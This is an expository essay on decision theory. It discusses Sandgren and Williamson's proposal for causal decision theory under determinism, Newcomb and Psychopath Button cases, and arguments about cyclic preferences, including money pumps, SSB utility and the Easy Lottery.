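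In Betting on the Past, Bet 1 is worth $1 and Bet 2 is worth $2 under SDT. In the original Betting on the Laws, you don't know what L determines you to do, so you set nothing aside, and SDT recommends the same choice as CDT. Williamson and Sandgren therefore need one of the two repairs as well as SDT.

A causalist could instead deny that these cases involve decisions at all. Howard Sobel argued that you can't consistently think both acts are open to you. In James Joyce's subtler version, you face no real choice if each state in your description of the problem settles what you do. Sandgren and Williamson reply with a case in which each state rules out only one of three acts. Act 1 pays $100 in the state that rules it out and nothing in the others. Act 2 pays nothing in the state that rules it out and $10 in the others, and so does Act 3. With equal credence in the three states, CDT values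 Act 1 at about $33 and the others at about $7, although nobody can gain anything from Act 1 without breaking the laws of nature. SDT values Act 1 at nothing and the others at $10. Two acts are open in every state, so Joyce and Sobel can't dismiss this case as a non-decision.

### Is SDT still a causal theory?

Ahmed maintains that any theory worth calling causal must give some weight to what would happen if you did what you certainly won't do. Sandgren and Williamson answer that they set outcomes aside because it is futile to try to break the laws, and that this reason doesn't depend on whether the act would be bad news. They then evaluate acts by their effects, as any causalist would.

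This distinction is clearest when you are certain that an outcome would break the laws. Sandgren and Williamson leave three options open for cases where you are only 99 per cent confident. You could set an outcome aside only when you are certain that it would break the laws, when your confidence passes some threshold, or when you know that it would break them. Under the first option, a tiny change in credence matters a great deal, but they think such a change can mark the difference between an impossible outcome and an unlikely one.

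Whichever option they choose, they need SDT to recommend two-boxing, since that is the main reason for being a causalist. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon (2022) accepts that SDT handles Ahmed's counterexamples and leaves room for choice under determinism, but doubts that it recommends two-boxing in every Newcomb case.

A version of Newcomb's problem raises this doubt. Suppose you are certain that the predictor can't be wrong, because she calculates your choice from the past and the laws. Two-boxing and finding a million would then break the laws, and so would one-boxing and finding nothing. With those outcomes set aside, SDT assigns a value of 1,000,000 to one-boxing and 1,000 to two-boxing, even though you have no more influence over the box's contents than before. If high confidence is enough to set outcomes aside, the same can happen with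 a predictor who is merely very reliable.

In a more general argument, Ahmed treats an ordinary predictor as a lottery between one who is certainly right and one who is certainly wrong. If you set aside the outcomes that conflict with each, the values for a 99 per cent predictor are the same as EDT's, 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing. Sandgren and Williamson make the good reply that "the predictor is right" is not a dependency hypothesis, because if she has correctly predicted that you will one-box, you could make her wrong by two-boxing. But this reply doesn't cover the predictor who calculates from the laws, because the states in that case are just the box being full or empty. Sandgren and Williamson do not seem to have published an answer to Solomon. Their work on determinism is in Chapter 3 of Williamson's thesis (listed as Chapter 4 in the acknowledgments), which doesn't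 answer him either.

Kment agrees that SDT, together with either repair, gets both of Ahmed's cases right. He objects that this takes two unrelated changes, and that the result still fails in his own variant. A coin with a 60 per cent chance of tails landed yesterday, and you are certain of determinism. If you raise your arm, you win $1 if the coin landed heads or the past determined that you would not raise it. If you keep your arm down, you win $1 if the coin landed tails and the past determined that you would not raise it. If you raise your arm, the past can't have determined that you wouldn't, so you win only if the coin landed heads, which has a 40 per cent chance. If you keep it down, you win if the coin landed tails, which has a 60 per cent chance. So you should keep it down. But winning and losing are both lawfully possible whichever you do, so under SDT you set nothing aside, and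 SDT gives the same verdict as CDT, which favours raising your arm.

Sandgren and Williamson could get Kment's answer by dividing the states more finely, according to both the coin and what the past determines. They would then set aside the right states and value the options at 0.4 and 0.6. But this division would turn SDT into EDT in any Newcomb case where you are certain of determinism. When evaluating one-boxing, you would set aside every state in which the past determines that you two-box, leaving a 99 per cent chance of a million. Kment accepts this consequence. In his theory, you follow EDT on the assumption that facts outside your influence determine your act, follow CDT on the assumption that they don't, and weight the two results by your credences. Sandgren and Williamson can't accept the consequence without giving up two-boxing for everyone who is certain of determinism.

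Wolfgang Schwarz questions whether CDT needed SDT. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a commentary on a chapter of Ahmed's book, he shares the intuition that you should endorse L, but not the intuition about Betting on the Past. To him that case looks like Newcomb's Problem, with the distant past in the role of the predictor. He suspects that people's intuitions come from imagining a bookmaker who settles the bet by watching what you do. In that version you are betting on your own act, which you control, so CDT already gives the answer Ahmed wants. Schwarz had proposed an approach like the impossible-worlds repair, but now leans towards saying there is no fact about what you should do in either of Ahmed's cases.

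Adam Elga has since argued that no single way of supposing that you act differently can both give sensible advice about betting on deterministic laws and favour two-boxing when the payoffs depend on those laws. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2024) replies that a causalist need not evaluate both problems by making counterfactual suppositions from the same initial credences, partly because your own decision can change the credences you should use.

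### The Psychopath Button

That kind of change is also central to Andy Egan's Psychopath Button puzzle, which does not involve determinism. You can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like a world without psychopaths, but not if you are one of them. You are confident that you aren't, and equally confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

Suppose pressing is worth 10 if you are not a psychopath and −90 if you are, and doing nothing is worth 0. If you are 95 per cent confident that you are not a psychopath, CDT values pressing at 9.5 − 4.5 = 5, so according to CDT you should press. But anyone who presses will almost certainly die, and Egan takes this to be a counterexample to CDT.

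Williamson defends the traditional form of CDT in "Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths" (2021). He draws on an argument, also used by Ahmed, that compares two buttons. Button A is Egan's, which kills all psychopaths. Button B does the same and costs a small fee, but pressing it is not evidence that you are a psychopath. If B is your only button, you should press it, because you are probably not a psychopath. If you must press either A or B, you should press A, because it does the same thing without the fee. So pressing A is better than pressing B, and pressing B is better than pressing nothing. It seems to follow that pressing A is better than pressing nothing, and is therefore rational.

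Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, rejects the last step. When you must press one of the two buttons, you expect to follow CDT and press A, which is evidence that you are probably a psychopath. Pressing A is then worth about −90, and it beats B only because B is worth −91. That ranking doesn't show how A compares with doing nothing. Schwarz thinks that in Egan's original case you should end up undecided, leaning 90 per cent towards doing nothing and 10 per cent towards pressing. Your credence that you are a psychopath is then 0.1, and pressing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as doing nothing.

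Schwarz's objection to the two-button argument is convincing, since there is no reason to expect A to have the same value when the alternatives and your beliefs about yourself differ. But it doesn't help Egan much, because a causalist who accepts it can still deny that CDT tells you to press. Sandgren and Williamson are less willing to accept this sort of indecision in Simone's case, which is unstable in the same way. They think she should not be indifferent about a bet she can only lose.

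### Choosing between CDT and EDT

In his papers on determinism, Williamson sides with CDT. He and Sandgren write that they "want to remain causalists" while accepting that determinism may be true, and they designed SDT to keep what makes CDT attractive. In his thesis, he takes a pluralist view, on which neither CDT nor EDT has been refuted.

The Psychopath Button shows one advantage of EDT over CDT. As Schwarz notes, under EDT what you should do doesn't depend on what you believe you will do. Given that you press, you will very likely die, so you shouldn't press, and this answer stays the same as you deliberate. A causalist may start out in favour of pressing, change her mind as soon as she decides to press, and end up without a settled answer.

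Ahmed's cases also favour EDT as a practical guide. To use it, you only need to ask what is likely to happen given each choice. Under EDT, you would endorse L if it is probably true, and take Bet 2 because it will get you $2 rather than $1. You don't need a view about miracles, impossible worlds or which outcomes to set aside.

This will not persuade a committed two-boxer, because a theory can be easy to follow and still lead to bad choices. If she is right about Newcomb's Problem, following EDT means giving up $1,000.

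## Preferences that run in a circle

CDT and EDT use different probabilities, but both assign a utility to every outcome, as do expected utility theory, REU and WLU. This only makes sense if you can rank outcomes from best to worst. In Chapters 5 and 6 of his thesis, Williamson asks whether someone could rationally have cyclic preferences, which rule out such a ranking. His example is a person who prefers Abba to Bach, Bach to Chopin and Chopin to Abba.

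### Where a circle might come from

Circular preferences are less strange than they sound. Suppose you judge concerts by how danceable, complex and moving the music is, and prefer one concert to another if it does better on at least two of the three.

| Standard | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danceable | Abba | Bach | Chopin |
| Complex | Bach | Chopin | Abba |
| Moving | Chopin | Abba | Bach |

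Abba beats Bach on danceability and feeling, Bach beats Chopin on danceability and complexity, and Chopin beats Abba on complexity and feeling. Majority voting can produce the same circle, with three voters in place of the three standards. You could avoid the circle by marking each concert out of ten on each standard and adding up the marks, but that requires a common scale for danceability and complexity, which you may not have.

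Preferences can also run in a circle when some differences are too small to notice. Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher who argues that rational preferences are never cyclic, gives an example in *Money-Pump Arguments*. You can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar in your coffee and two, or between two and three, so in each case you prefer less sugar. But you can taste the difference between one lump and three, and you prefer three.

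Some philosophers think such preferences can be rational. Transitivity requires you to prefer A to C if you prefer A to B and B to C. In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Baumann (2022) argues that rational preferences have to be transitive only in some cases.

### The money pump

The usual objection to such preferences is that someone could use them to take your money. Suppose you have a ticket to hear Abba, and each of your preferences is strong enough that you would pay a dollar to act on it. You give a trader your Abba ticket and a dollar for a Chopin ticket. You then pay a dollar to swap Chopin for Bach, and another to swap Bach for Abba. You now have the ticket you started with and are three dollars poorer.

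A defender of cyclic preferences can reply that you would foresee this. Suppose you know about all three offers, and that the trading ends if you refuse one. You can predict that you would accept the last swap, so accepting the second means ending up with the Abba ticket and three dollars poorer. You would rather keep the Chopin ticket, so you refuse the second swap. You have then paid one dollar for a ticket you prefer to the one you had, which is a reasonable trade.

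But foresight doesn't protect you from every trader. Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz devised a pump that works on people who look ahead. A version of it has three stages:

1. You can pay a dollar for an Abba ticket and leave, or continue.
2. You can take a free Bach ticket and leave, or continue.
3. You can take a free Abba ticket or a free Chopin ticket.

At the third stage you would take Chopin, so at the second stage you are choosing between Bach and Chopin, and you would take Bach. At the first stage you are therefore choosing between Bach for nothing and Abba for a dollar, and you pay the dollar. Yet you could have had Abba for nothing by continuing twice.

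The best remaining defence is to make a plan and stick to it. You could decide at the start to continue twice and take the free Abba ticket, even though you will prefer Chopin when the time comes. Critics find this hard to accept, because at the third stage the trader's earlier offers no longer matter and nothing stops you from taking the ticket you prefer. However, WLU can also lead you to make plans that you later want to abandon. Anyone who accepts WLU, as Williamson and Bottomley do, must therefore allow that a rational person can face such a conflict, and cannot treat it alone as proof that cyclic preferences are irrational.

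### Choosing from all three at once

Gustafsson also has a version that needs no series of trades. Suppose a friend offers you one free ticket and lets you pick the concert. You prefer Chopin to Abba, Bach to Chopin, and Abba to Bach. Whatever you do, you act against one of your preferences, and neither foresight nor planning can help, because you make only one choice.

The defender has to say that it can be rational to choose one option when you prefer another that is available. This is a real concession, since the point of a preference seems to be to guide your choice. But the defender can keep much of that idea by saying that a preference between two things settles what to do when they are the only options. With three options in a circle, your preferences can still guide you if some are stronger than others. Williamson's rule for such cases is to choose the "Least Bad" option.

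To apply the rule, you need a measure of how strongly you prefer one thing to another. Ordinary utilities can't measure this here, because they would rank the concerts. Williamson uses the mathematician Peter Fishburn's theory of skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility, which assigns a number φ(x, y) to each pair of outcomes rather than to each outcome. The number is positive if you prefer x to y, negative if you prefer y to x, and zero if you are indifferent. "Skew-symmetric" means that swapping the outcomes changes only the sign, so φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y).

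Suppose you have the following preferences between concerts. The numbers are invented, and a positive number means that you prefer the concert on the left to the one at the top.

| | Abba | Bach | Chopin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abba | 0 | 5 | −2 |
| Bach | −5 | 0 | 3 |
| Chopin | 2 | −3 | 0 |

If you prefer Chopin to Abba by 2, Bach to Chopin by 3 and Abba to Bach by 5, each option is worse than one of the others. Under the Least Bad rule you should choose Abba, because it falls short by the smallest amount.

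The rule also stops you from wasting money. Suppose your friend adds a fourth option, an Abba ticket that costs a dollar. That option compares a little worse with Chopin than the free Abba ticket does, so the free Abba ticket is still the least bad option.

### Comparing lotteries

The numbers get their meaning from choices that involve risk. To compare two lotteries, p and q, you take every possible prize from p with every possible prize from q, and average the φ numbers according to the chances:

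φ(p, q) = Σ Σ p(x) × q(y) × φ(x, y)

Here p(x) is the chance that p gives you x, and q(y) is the chance that q gives you y. You should prefer p if the result is positive. For example, comparing an even chance of Bach or Chopin with a guaranteed Abba ticket gives 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 2 = −1.5, so you should take the Abba ticket. You would be indifferent if the chance of Chopin were 5/7, because 5/7 × 2 and 2/7 × 5 are equal. An observer could infer from this indifference that your preference for Abba over Bach is two and a half times as strong as your preference for Chopin over Abba.

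If φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), the theory reduces to expected utility theory. If φ(x, y) = w(x) × w(y) × [u(x) − u(y)], it gives the same preferences as WLU. Like WLU, SSB utility satisfies Betweenness. If you are indifferent between p and q, φ(p, q) = 0, so a mixture of the two also scores 0 against each. SSB utility is therefore a natural theory for someone who likes WLU but doesn't think options must form a ranking.

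It also offers another way out of Gustafsson's single choice. Suppose you can use a random device that gives you a 30 per cent chance of Abba, a 20 per cent chance of Bach and a 50 per cent chance of Chopin. Against a guaranteed Abba ticket, this lottery scores 0.2 × (−5) + 0.5 × 2 = 0, and it also scores 0 against Bach and against Chopin. So you don't prefer any of the three concerts to the lottery. But once the device has picked a concert, you will again prefer a different one. Your friend also might not let you use such a device.

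### An option that loses to everything

The Least Bad rule has an awkward consequence. Suppose your friend also has a ticket for Dvořák, and you prefer each of the other concerts to Dvořák by only 0.5.

| Option | Preferred alternatives | Largest shortfall | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abba | Chopin | 2 | 2 |
| Bach | Abba | 5 | 5 |
| Chopin | Bach | 3 | 3 |
| Dvořák | Abba, Bach and Chopin | 0.5 | 1.5 |

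Dvořák is the least bad, whether you look at the largest shortfall or the total. So the rule allows you to choose a concert that you like less than every alternative.

Williamson accepts this result. The case for accepting it is that in the original choice between three concerts, you already had to pick one even though you preferred another. If that can be rational, the number of options you prefer may matter less than how strongly you prefer them. You prefer some options to Dvořák only slightly, but you prefer Chopin to Abba by four times as much.

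A critic will say that this takes the wrong lesson from the circle. You had an excuse for choosing Abba, because every concert in the circle loses to another one, but you could have avoided choosing Dvořák, which loses to all the others. Your friend could also offer to exchange your Dvořák ticket for any of the others, and you would pay for the exchange. Voting theorists make a similar complaint about election methods that can elect a candidate who would lose to every rival in a two-way contest.

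One repair would be to rule out Dvořák first and apply the Least Bad rule only to the options in the circle. You would then choose Abba, which agrees with most people's judgement about the case. But if the aim is to keep the shortfall small, a defender of the original rule can ask why you should accept a shortfall of 2 when one of 0.5 is available. The critic's position is stronger, though, because the rule is supposed to help you act on your preferences, and you prefer every other option to Dvořák.

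### The Easy Lottery

The Easy Lottery is Williamson's own challenge to people who defend cyclic preferences. He also presents it in the *Noûs* article "A Risky Challenge for Intransitive Preferences". A lottery has three tickets, each equally likely to win, and you can choose between two ways of assigning the prizes.

| | Ticket 1 wins | Ticket 2 wins | Ticket 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assignment | Abba | Bach | Chopin |
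| Second assignment | Bach | Chopin | Abba |

The first assignment gives you Abba rather than Bach if ticket 1 wins, Bach rather than Chopin if ticket 2 wins, and Chopin rather than Abba if ticket 3 wins. You prefer its prize whichever ticket wins, so by State-wise Dominance you should prefer the first assignment. If your preferences are strong enough, you should also pay a small fee for it.

But both assignments give you a one-third chance of each concert. They differ only in which numbers go with which prizes, and the numbers don't matter to you. According to what Williamson calls the Relabelling Principle, you should not care about this difference, and it would be bizarre to pay for it.

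Replies to the money pump don't help here because you make a single choice, so you have no later trades to foresee and no plan to stick to. Gustafsson's single choice involved three options, each worse than another, but this one involves only two. You can keep your cyclic preferences only by giving up either State-wise Dominance or the Relabelling Principle.

### Giving up dominance

SSB utility satisfies the Relabelling Principle. Because the formula depends only on the chances of the prizes, it compares the assignments as if each had a separate draw. There are nine equally likely pairs of prizes. In three pairs the prizes are the same, three favour the first assignment by 5, 3 and 2, and three favour the second by the same amounts. The total is 0, so you should be indifferent.

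The drawback is that you ignore something you know. There is only one draw, and whichever ticket wins, you will prefer what the first assignment gives you. Suppose you take the second assignment because you are indifferent. Whatever the winning number is, you will be willing to pay to switch to the first assignment as soon as you learn it. You could have predicted this and chosen the first assignment for free.

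This fits Williamson's wider view that most dominance principles have exceptions. A defender could keep State-wise Dominance for cases where the outcomes form a ranking and drop it when they run in a circle. The usual argument for dominance is that an act that does better in every state can't be worse overall. But in the Easy Lottery the two assignments contain the same three prizes, and it's hard to see how one set of prizes could be better than itself, so the restriction is less arbitrary than it first looks. However, it removes one of the few principles that still apply to people with cyclic preferences.

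### Paying for new labels

The other response is to keep State-wise Dominance and pay. Fishburn's numbers give this result if you compare the prizes ticket by ticket instead of in every combination. The first assignment is then better by (5 + 3 + 2) / 3, or about 3.3. Regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, similarly compares what you get with what you would have got from the other option in the same state.

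Someone who takes this view can say that she is paying for a concert she likes better than the one she would otherwise have had, which the new labels guarantee, and not for the labels themselves. But she must accept that two lotteries with the same chances of the same prizes can differ in value. Expected utility theory, REU and WLU all rule this out, so she has to reject all three as general theories.

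She also faces a new circle. A third assignment puts Chopin on ticket 1, Abba on ticket 2 and Bach on ticket 3. On every ticket, it is better than the first assignment and worse than the second. So if she starts with the first assignment, she will pay to swap it for the third, pay again for the second and pay once more to get the first back. If she can choose from all three at once, each option is worse than one of the others on every ticket. The Least Bad rule would let her choose any of them, since the shortfall is the same for each, but whichever she chose would be dominated.

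If both responses require giving up too much, the remaining possibility is that cyclic preferences are irrational. The Easy Lottery would then provide an argument against them that avoids the usual disputes about trading over time.

A defender can point out that dominance sometimes conflicts with relabelling even for people whose preferences don't run in a circle. In *Strict Dominance and Symmetry*, Pruss describes two wagers on a spinner that is equally likely to stop at any point. The wagers differ only in where the zero mark is, yet one always pays more than the other. So someone who simply prefers more money to less also has to choose between the two principles.

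However, Pruss's wagers depend on infinitely many possible results and on the axiom of choice, a mathematical assumption used to prove that certain sets exist even when nobody can specify them. People can reasonably doubt that their ordinary principles should hold in such cases. By contrast, anyone could run the Easy Lottery, which needs only three tickets.

Risk also creates problems for people who can't rank some outcomes. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) presents a puzzle about people who value things in several ways and so have gaps in their preferences rather than circles. He develops a new theory of choice for them, but also asks whether the puzzle shows that such gaps are irrational.
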